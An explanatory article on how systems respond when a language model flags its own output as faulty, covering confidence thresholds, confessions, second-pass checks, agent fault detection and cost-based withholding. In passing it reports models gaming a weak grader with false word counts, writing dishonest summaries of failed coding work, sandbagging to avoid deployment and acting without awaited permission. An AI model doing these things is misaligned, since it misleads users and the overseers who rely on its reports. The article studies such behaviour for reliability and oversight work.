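# What deployed systems should do when a model flags its own output as faulty

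## What it means for a model to flag its own output

A *self-flag*, or flag for short, is any signal from a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants) that its own output is or may be faulty. The signal may be a low confidence score, an "I don't know", or a note that the answer missed one of the instructions. Faults include false statements, breaches of instructions and actions that nobody authorised. The model only produces the flag, and the software around it determines what happens next, such as whether the user sees the answer or whether a purchase goes through.

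### The forms a flag takes

The simplest flag to build is a number, such as a score from 0 to 100 that a developer prompts the model to attach to each answer, rating how likely the answer is to be right. In the method from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the system divides the score by 100, corrects the result using separate data with known answers, and accepts the model's answer only if the corrected figure reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the answer counts as flagged. A developer can also take a probability directly from the model's output layer instead of having the model write a score. Both are self-flags because the same model produces the answer and the number.

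When a flag is based on a confidence score, much depends on the threshold. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Across 87 of them, the average estimate was 0.617, but the model solved only nine. No estimate was below 0.5, so a system that flagged only the answers rated more likely wrong than right would have missed all 78 failures. The estimates were still informative, since the model solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 0.80 and 0.89 but only two of the 42 it had rated between 0.50 and 0.59.

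A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so a model can be badly overconfident and still give a usable flag. For the same reason, recalibrating the scores may not help much. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions in African languages and recalibrated the scores for each language. The scores moved closer to the true success rates, but the share of questions a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate stayed the same.

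A model can also decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, counts a range of behaviour as declining, including partial refusals such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". A model that says only "I don't know" flags a problem and withholds an answer at the same time. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this behaviour from a threshold. Its model chooses from a list of options and learns in training to pick "I don't know" as one of them. Whoever calls the model sets the threshold and can change it at any time without retraining. An application can use both.

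In a second pass, the system shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct, which takes extra computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small open models on multiple-choice questions. The study compared how much weight each model gave to "True" and to "False" as its next word, and did not use any written verdict. This also gives a number between 0 and 1, so a second pass needs a threshold too. On hard reasoning questions, the check separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a standard first-pass probability did, at least for some of the models. On questions about popular misconceptions, it was sometimes worse.

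OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced the *confession*, a separate report that the system requests after the model answers. Training rewards the report only for honesty. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, regardless of their actual length. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not met.

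In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model sort confessions into five groups. A confession could tie the bad behaviour to a failed instruction, mention it only in another part of the report, express uncertainty about whether it had happened, leave it out, or deny it. A developer who wants to turn confessions into flags has to decide whether an uncertain one counts. Counting it will catch more faults, but will probably also flag more sound answers.

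An agent, which is a model with tools that let it run code or send messages, can flag doubt by stopping to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warned that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

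Many stops have little to do with doubt about the work. In Anthropic's data, 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, but another 12% were to request missing credentials or access, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some stops follow a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, describes a policy that requires the agent to pause for approval in some cases, such as before certain purchases. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) treats confirmations required by policy as ordinary actions and reserves "clarify" for doubt about what the user wants. Counts of self-flags should also exclude required confirmations, or they will mostly reflect how strict the policy is.

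Agents can also fail to ask when they should. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models instructions of varying ambiguity about where to place pieces. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text.

### What does not count

An *external monitor* is a separate model or program that judges the output, so its alarms are not self-flags. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex has a monitor called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a broader monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools.

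A monitor remains external even when it reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has the same weights as the model that answered, and can draw on internal states that were never written out. A monitor of the chain of thought has access only to the text. But a confession follows a fixed form, and a monitor reading the reasoning may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

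Wen and colleagues give three grounds for not answering: the question has no good answer, the model isn't confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Declining for lack of confidence is a self-flag. So is declining because the question has no good answer, since any definite answer would be faulty. Refusing on the third ground is not a self-flag. A chatbot that won't explain how to make a weapon may be able to do so correctly, and its refusal is a response to the request, not to a fault in its answer.

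A polite hedge such as "I may be mistaken, so please check" is harder to classify, because it can express doubt about a particular answer or just be a habit. It is informative only if it appears more often on faulty answers than on sound ones. A chatbot that added it to every reply would mark every faulty answer without helping anyone find them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found only a weak connection between models' measured doubt and their hedging. Hedges can even do harm. According to the National Law Review's summary, OpenAI warned that a cautious tone in GPT-4's answers can make users trust and rely on them more.

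### When the flag arrives, and what the system can do

A confidence score, an "I don't know" or the result of a second pass normally comes before the system releases the answer. At that point, a mistaken flag can at worst waste some time or lose a good answer.

An agent should ask about an action before taking it, but asking only helps if the agent waits for a reply. OpenAI reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking challenges. The model often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

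Other flags arrive after someone has used the output. Confessions are the main case, and Barak and colleagues describe them as retrospective, meaning that they report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. A system could hold the answer until the confession arrives, but the user would have to wait longer. Once the user has sent the letter or run the code, the damage can only be corrected. For agents, that is often possible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public interface for developers looked irreversible.

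The system can respond to a flag in four ways. *Withholding* means holding back the output and telling the user so, which researchers call abstention. *Resampling* means discarding the output and having a model generate another. *Escalation* means passing the case to a person to decide, which researchers call deferral. *Silent logging* means releasing the output unchanged and recording the flag where the user doesn't see it.

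### Four measures

*Flag recall* is the share of faulty outputs that the model flags. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. A flag on a sound output is a *false flag*.

The other two describe the system once it has acted. *Coverage* is the share of requests it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among the answers it releases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its coverage was therefore 48% and its selective risk 26/48, or 54%. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its selective risk 76%. The older model is slightly better if judged only by the share of right answers.

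Changing the threshold for flagging an answer changes all four measures. Allahyar and colleagues published their model's coverage and accuracy at several thresholds, from which the flag's recall and precision can be calculated. Out of every 100 answers, 18.5 were wrong. A threshold of 0.8 left 67.9 answers unflagged, of which 5%, or 3.4, were wrong. The 32.1 flagged answers therefore contained the other 15.1 errors, so the flag's recall was 15.1/18.5, or about 82%, and its precision was 15.1/32.1, or about 47%.

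| Confidence needed | Coverage | Selective risk | Flag recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% | 32% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% | 82% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% | 92% | 39% |

A stricter threshold catches more errors and throws away more good answers. At 0.9, six in ten of the flagged answers were right.

### An assistant with 10,000 answers a day

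Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 (5%) are faulty and 9,500 are sound. The model flags 80% of the faulty answers (400) and 5% of the sound ones (475). Of the 875 flagged answers, 400 are faulty, a precision of 46%. Of the 9,125 unflagged answers, 100 are faulty, or 1.1%.

The flag is equally good whether the system withholds flagged outputs or only logs them. But withholding all of them reduces coverage from 100% to 91.25% and selective risk from 5% to 1.1%, while logging changes neither.

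Misses can be counted as a share of faulty answers or as a share of all answers. The flag misses 20% of the faulty answers, but missed faults make up only 1% of all answers. OpenAI's published false-negative rate for confessions is of the second kind. It is the probability that a model breaks an instruction and also fails to confess, so it can't be read as one minus recall.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. Write *b* for the share of answers that are faulty, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound answers that the flag wrongly marks. Then

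precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the assistant improves until only 1% of its answers are faulty, and the flag's error rates stay the same, the flag catches 80 of the 100 faulty answers and wrongly marks 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. The number of flags drops from 875 to 575, but precision drops to 14%, so about six in seven flags are false. For half the flags to be right again, the flag could wrongly mark only 0.8% of sound answers, about a sixth of its present rate.

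Serious faults can be much rarer than that. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and an external monitor marked 34 of them, or 0.063%, as seriously misaligned. The last row of the table uses 0.063% as the true fault rate, with the same flag as the example.

| Faulty answers | Right flags | False flags | Precision | Faults left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 100 of 9,125 |
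| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 of 9,425 |
| 0.063% | 5 | 500 | 1% | 1 of 9,495 |

For the same reason, precision measured on a benchmark won't hold in a service where errors are rarer. At a threshold of 0.8, the flag that Allahyar and colleagues measured has almost the same recall and precision as the one in the example. But 18.5% of the answers in their test were wrong, and the flag wrongly marked about 21% of the correct ones. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same for the assistant with 5% faulty answers, about 17% of the flagged answers would be faulty.

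## How reliable self-flags are

Every response to a flag depends on the model flagging faulty outputs at a higher rate than sound ones. If it flags both at the same rate, withholding the flagged answers lowers coverage without changing selective risk. A person reviewing the flagged cases would do just as well with a random sample.

### Why a model might admit a fault

Confessions, which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write, are an attempt to train a flag that meets this standard. A separate reward model scores the three parts of each confession: whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the verdicts on them are accurate and whether the uncertainties are covered. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn a second one by admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to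 an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. The arrangement would break down if the developer began to punish answers because of what the confessions revealed.

A model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that both graders can be fooled, but argue that lying to the second brings less reward. In their example, a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of getting past the grader, so the trick is the better policy. The odds change in the confession, because a model that used a trick can show how it worked. If a denial would get past the grader half the time, and an honest admission would convince it more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. An admission is also easier to check, since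 the grader only has to verify one named fault rather than search the whole answer.

The argument holds only if the grader credits admissions more often than denials. This is easily true for crude cheating but might not be for a subtle fault. Suppose the grader would almost never find the fault unaided, so it accepts 99.9% of denials, and suppose it misunderstands an honest account of the fault one time in twenty. Denying the fault then earns more than admitting it. So this kind of training should work best on faults the grader has a fair chance of finding by itself, and there is less reason to expect it to work on subtler ones.

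The grader judges the evidence in the report, so it doesn't need to know in advance which answers were faulty. This matters because a developer who already knew could penalise the faults directly. It also means that OpenAI could add confessions to all of its ordinary training tasks, which would make a model less likely to learn to confess only in situations that resemble a safety test.

### What the confession experiments found

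The letter with the false word counts came from an experiment that tested this argument. OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions, on tasks where each sentence had to have a set number of words. The grader was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to exploit this with tricks like the false counts. The grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the instructions. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model graded them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply.

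This is good evidence that a gullible grader doesn't necessarily produce dishonest confessions. But a wrong word count is among the easiest faults to verify once someone points to the sentence, so we can't infer from this experiment what would happen with a fault that the grader would struggle to recognise even after a full explanation.

OpenAI's headline figure comes from a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating, made-up facts and violations of instructions. Averaged across these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all test cases, so flag recall, the share of faults the model confessed to, depends on how often it misbehaved. Recall would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, but 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when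 it had misbehaved, which suggests recall was closer to the higher figure. The tests also differ from ordinary use, where nobody is trying to provoke faults.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training its confessions usually reported good behaviour or didn't raise the subject. After bad behaviour, the trained model's confessions were much more likely to name an instruction it had failed to follow, whereas those from before training had often expressed only uncertainty. Training therefore seems to have raised recall without adding many false flags.

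Results appeared to get worse after training on one test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit, and the judge counted many of these confessions as misses. They are misses for someone studying the model's motives, but the admission that the answer was wrong would have been enough for a system that only has to decide whether to release it.

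The remaining failures matter more for deployed systems. According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring for anyone worried about deceit, but an ordinary assistant's errors are probably mostly honest mistakes, such as wrong dates and misread requests, which a confession is least likely to catch.

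Another objection, which Barak and colleagues raise themselves, is that even an honest confession can leave out a problem that its fixed form doesn't cover. They regard confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary, and compared them in early tests of whether a monitor could detect that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though adding confessions sometimes helped. They point out that the tests suited confessions badly, because following a hint isn't necessarily wrongdoing. The tests also illustrate the objection, since a form built around instructions has no obvious place to record that a hint swayed the answer.

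Confessions have one clear advantage over reading the model's reasoning, because they still worked when the model wrote out no reasoning. It is an open question whether they also benefit from the model's access to its own internal states. Barak and colleagues propose testing this by having a model confess to faults in another model's answers, but they have not yet run the test. If those confessions were as accurate as confessions about the model's own answers, the access would not be adding much.

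### Checking an answer in a second pass

Asking a model whether its answer is right requires no training, but it takes a second call to the model. Phalod measured how much that call helps by comparing it with two signals that don't need one. Both use the log-probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. One is their average over the length of the answer, and the other is their sum.

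The table gives the results for Qwen-7B, the model on which the second pass did best. ARC-Challenge consists of hard reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. At 80% coverage, the system drops the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence. The last column gives the largest share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 10% or less.

| Test | Signal | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
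|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total log-probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Second pass | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Total log-probability | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Second pass | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model got 39.8% of the questions wrong. Dropping the fifth of its answers that scored lowest in the second pass cut the error rate on the rest to 27.1%. This means that for every 100 answers, the check flagged 20, and about 18 of those were wrong (91% precision, 46% recall). When average log-probability was used instead, only about 10 of the 20 flagged answers were wrong, little better than the 8 expected from picking 20 at random.

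The comparison with total log-probability is harder to interpret. Total log-probability had a lower error rate than the second pass at 80% coverage and a higher one at 50%. But the two methods sometimes choose different answers, since the second pass checks the answer with the best average and the other method picks the one with the best total. Some of the difference may therefore come from better answers rather than a better flag. Either way, a developer should try total log-probability, which is free, before paying for a second call.

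On TruthfulQA, the second pass was of little use even for Qwen-7B, and it was harmful for some models. A standard measure of such a signal is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for a signal with no information. The second pass scored 36% for TinyLlama-1.1B, so a system that relied on it would have tended to throw away right answers and keep wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B, scored slightly below 50% on both tests. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the prompt as an audit of the answer raised the TruthfulQA figure from 55% to 62%.

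Phalod suggests that a model may recognise a slip in shaky reasoning but fail to see that a fluent answer is false. This is a natural explanation, since the belief that produced a wrong answer is still there when the model checks it. But the two tests differ in other ways too, and Phalod doesn't claim to have shown the cause. The models are also tiny by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's best systems. The difference between tasks is more useful because it shows that a developer can't validate a second pass on one kind of question and assume it will work on another.

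### Predicting failure before answering

A model can also flag a likely failure in advance. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between solving a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. Prompting alone was unreliable because the models tended to overestimate their abilities.

Training greatly improved the models' choices. The researchers had each model attempt every training question five times, labelled the question as solvable or not, and then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the label. They scored the choices with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two options and is 1 when every choice is right. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, and the model kept its problem-solving ability. Fine-tuning the models directly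 on the labels alone instead left them, on average, with about a third of their original performance in mathematics.

A model can flag about as many outputs as are faulty and still flag the wrong ones. One of the weaker training methods produced a model that chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and delegate the rest, when it could solve 81.8%. Only 79% of its individual choices to solve or delegate were right, compared with 81.8% for a model that never delegated and 87.8% for one trained with reinforcement learning. An operator who checks only that the number of flags roughly matches the number of faults could easily miss that the flags are no more useful than having none.

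In mathematics, Yang and colleagues counted a question as solvable if any of five attempts was right. A model can therefore be correct to keep a question and still get it wrong when a user asks it once, so even the better choices don't predict whether a single answer will be right.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Agents build on whatever their tools return, so a faulty tool result can make their own output faulty. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice such faults. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, a trading interface and a file system. Partway through a run, the test software introduced one fault. In some runs, the tool call returned an error message because the tool had timed out, disappeared or had a parameter renamed. In others, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong result,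 such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs where the result was wrong but plausible. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked properly, so they were only about twice as likely to flag a plausible wrong value as a correct one. The three kinds of error message produced almost identical rates even though they called for quite different repairs, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the message itself.

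A judge model decided from the agent's text whether the agent had noticed a problem, so an agent that noticed one but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. This is a limitation for a study of awareness, but it is the right measure for a study of flags because the surrounding system can act only on what the agent reports. The judge agreed with a human coder in about 86% of the cases both labelled.

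Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state the model had reached without a fault. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't. This raw comparison is misleading because some faults were easier to recover from than others. Agents noticed a missing tool 91% of the time but recovered in only 40% of those runs, since noticing the fault doesn't restore the tool. They often overlooked a corrupted value but recovered in 60% of those runs.

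Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed the fault. After Kraishan also controlled for which model was running, the factor fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. The measure of recovery is also noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. On this evidence, noticing may help a little, but it clearly doesn't make recovery likely enough for a system to let the agent continue alone whenever it reports a problem.

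A more serious gap in the recovery figures is that they come from comparing only the state of the environment, such as which bookings exist, and leave out what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user still counts as "recovered" if it changes nothing in the account.

Kraishan also compared three models trained to reason at length with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, and recovery was about the same. An agent can evidently change course without reporting that anything went wrong, so a log of its remarks will undercount the faults it encountered.

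Asking agents to be more careful did not help either. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The agents noticed 59.6% of the plausible wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Sun and colleagues, whom Kraishan cites, had earlier found that a short warning did help models spot silent errors, but their models were judging one output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer task. A dedicated second pass over a tool's result might therefore work better than a general reminder, although Kraishan did not test one.

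### Reporting known flaws in finished work

When a coding agent finishes, the user often reads only its summary, so a summary that reports failing tests works as a flag. Anthropic tested whether its models write such summaries by having them summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported these results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

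Unlike OpenAI's 4.4%, Anthropic's percentages are miss rates among faulty outputs, because every session in its test had flaws to report. Fable 5 missed 4.6%, so its recall was about 95%, compared with about 35% for Sonnet 4.6. Willingness to report flaws can therefore differ greatly between models. The test included no sound work, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report flaws that aren't there. The flaws were also in plain view in the session, which makes the task closer to reading an error message than to finding a bug.

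Good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, released in July. The audit is separate from the coding-summary test, and cheema complains that the card gives little detail on how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness makes a model more candid, published figures for honest reporting will be too favourable. An operator can check by planting known flaws in realistic work and counting how many appear in the model's summaries.

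The same November card describes a fault that even a candid model is unlikely to report. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos 5.2 was useful for reviewing literature and running analyses in an exercise with teams of biologists. But it overestimated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work, an error that no failing test would reveal.

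### Which faults flags catch

Flags are most reliable when the model can already see a sign of the fault, such as an error message, a failing test, an instruction it can compare with its answer, or a shortcut it took on purpose. They are least reliable when the fault comes from something the model wrongly believes, such as a popular misconception, a misread instruction, or a false value that a tool returned in the proper format. Slips in reasoning fall in between, because rechecking sometimes exposes them.

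This affects which faults get through as well as how many. Suppose half of the 500 faulty answers a day in the earlier example come with a visible error, and the model flags faults at the rates Kraishan measured. It would catch about 375 and miss about 125, of which about 103 would have no visible sign of a fault. Users would also struggle to catch those, because the answers look fine to them too.

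Better training can make a model more likely to report what it has detected, but it can't supply evidence the model never had. Developers often can. Kraishan recommends validating the values that tools return when they reach the agent, as well as watching for error messages. A range check that rejects a fuel reading above the tank's capacity turns a silent fault into an explicit one, and the agents in the study responded to nine out of ten explicit faults.

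## Withholding the answer

Acting on a faulty answer usually harms a user more than getting no answer, so if a flagged answer is likely enough to be faulty, the user is better off without it. How likely it has to be depends on how harmful each outcome is, and C. K. Chow worked out the relation in a 1970 paper on recognition systems.

### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is faulty. Suppose that releasing a sound answer costs nothing, releasing a faulty one costs *L*, and giving no answer costs *A*. Releasing the answer then costs *pL* on average, while withholding it costs *A* whether or not it was sound. Withholding is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *A*, or

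*p* > *A*/*L*.

Say a user who gets no answer needs six minutes to look it up, and a user who gets a wrong one loses 30 minutes. With *A* = 6 and *L* = 30, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 20% chance of being faulty. A flagged answer therefore doesn't have to be *probably* faulty for the system to withhold it, and many of the withheld answers will be right.

If the user would notice the error and fix it in five minutes, *A*/*L* is 6/5, or 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the system should show the answer even when it is certainly wrong. If the error would waste 400 minutes of the user's time, *A*/*L* falls to 1.5%, and the system should withhold the answer when the probability of error is higher than that.

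The table applies these costs to the assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them faulty. Its flag marks 875 answers, 46% of which are faulty, and misses 100 faulty answers among the other 9,125.

| Cost of a released fault | Withhold above | Minutes lost if it releases everything | Minutes lost if it withholds flagged answers | Minutes lost if it withholds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
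| 5 | never | 2,500 | 5,750 | 60,000 |
| 30 | 20% | 15,000 | 8,250 | 60,000 |
| 400 | 1.5% | 200,000 | 45,250 | 60,000 |

Withholding flagged answers can become the worse choice as the model improves. If only 1% of the assistant's answers are faulty, the flag's precision drops from 46% to 14%, below the 20% limit. Withholding the flagged answers would then take up 4,050 minutes a day, compared with 3,000 for releasing everything.

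*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a 20% limit only has to determine whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, so estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But the estimate must be on the correct side of the limit, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The costs are usually unknown too. With the raw scores from the geometry conjectures, a 20% limit would have let through all eight answers rated between 0.80 and 0.89, five of which were wrong.

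Chow's rule also considers only two options, and a second attempt or a human reviewer may cost less than either.

### The risk-coverage curve

An operator sets one threshold for many answers. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve is flat if the confidence score is useless, but with a good score the risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage.

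Chow's rule picks a point on the curve. To find it, an operator should compare *A*/*L* with the error rate among the answers that a looser threshold would add, rather than with the selective risk. In Allahyar and colleagues' published results, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 released another 11.9 answers per 100 questions, of which about 16% were wrong. Lowering it further to 0.7 released another 8.2, of which about 33% were wrong. An operator whose *A*/*L* is 20% should therefore stop at 0.8. The selective risk at 0.7 is only 8%, but that average includes the safer answers that the stricter threshold would have released anyway.

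The curve also allows fair comparisons between systems. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall, but also fewer right ones. These results aren't enough to tell which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

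### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that worked on past questions may have done so by luck. Conformal methods allow for this by adding a safety margin. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The operator chooses a maximum error rate for released answers, such as 10%, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 5%. The model then answers calibration questions whose correct answers are known. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the answers that meet it and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. It selects the most permissive threshold for which this upper bound is no higher than the chosen maximum.

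The margin can be large. If 200 calibration answers clear a threshold, the threshold passes only if at most 12 of them (6%) are wrong. With fewer than 29 answers, no threshold can pass, even if every answer is right.

Poor confidence scores reduce the share of questions a model can answer, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the method let Qwen3-4B answer 85% and Gemma-3-4B only 29%, partly because Gemma spread its probability widely even when it was right.

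The guarantee depends on future questions being *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, which roughly means that both behave like random draws from the same pool. Salem and colleagues broke this condition by calibrating a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then making half of the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so the change had removed almost all of the safety margin. This test defined difficulty by the model's own scores, which made failure more likely. When difficulty was defined by another model's scores, the error rate still exceeded the budget in 31% of trials.

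Even without a shift, Qwen3-4B went over budget in 11% of trials, more than the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Searching through 100 thresholds for the most permissive one that passes may also have contributed, because each threshold is another chance to pass by luck.

Changing the prompt can do more damage than changing the questions. With the threshold unchanged, asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its error rate to 20.3%. Recalibrating brought the rate down to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A prompt in formal academic language had almost no effect. An operator can't easily tell in advance which edits are harmless, so each edit needs a new check against labelled questions.

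### Asking a model to withhold

A developer could skip the threshold and tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. They asked the model for a confidence score and told it that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. After every "I don't know", the researchers made the model guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer.

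| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | Points and principles | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary prompt | 96% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
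| Llama-3-8B | Threshold on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | Points and principles | 45% | 52% | 20% |

Just giving the models permission to say "I don't know" worked poorly. GPT-5 mini withheld over half of its correct answers, and Llama-3-8B stopped answering almost entirely. The points system worked better. It beat the plain threshold on Llama-3-8B but not on GPT-5 mini.

None of the three models correctly applied the scoring they were told about. A wrong answer scored 2 points less than a right one, and "I don't know" scored 0.6 less, so under Chow's rule a model should answer only when its chance of error is below 30%. A model that did this accurately would have a selective risk (the error rate on the questions it answers) below 30%. The selective risk was 36% for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama-3-8B and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

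Changing the points made the problem clearer. Without the principles in the prompt, GPT-5 mini's selective risk was 41.8%. Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 should have made it answer only when it was over 99% sure, but its selective risk was 42.5%. Multiplying the reward for "I don't know" by 100 lowered the risk to 28.5%, although a model maximizing its points would then never have answered.

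*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a milder version of this when a model was told how confident it had to be to answer. The model's confidence strongly predicted whether it would answer, so the model was using it. But a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the required threshold. If operators know how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, it is safer for them to collect the confidence score and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

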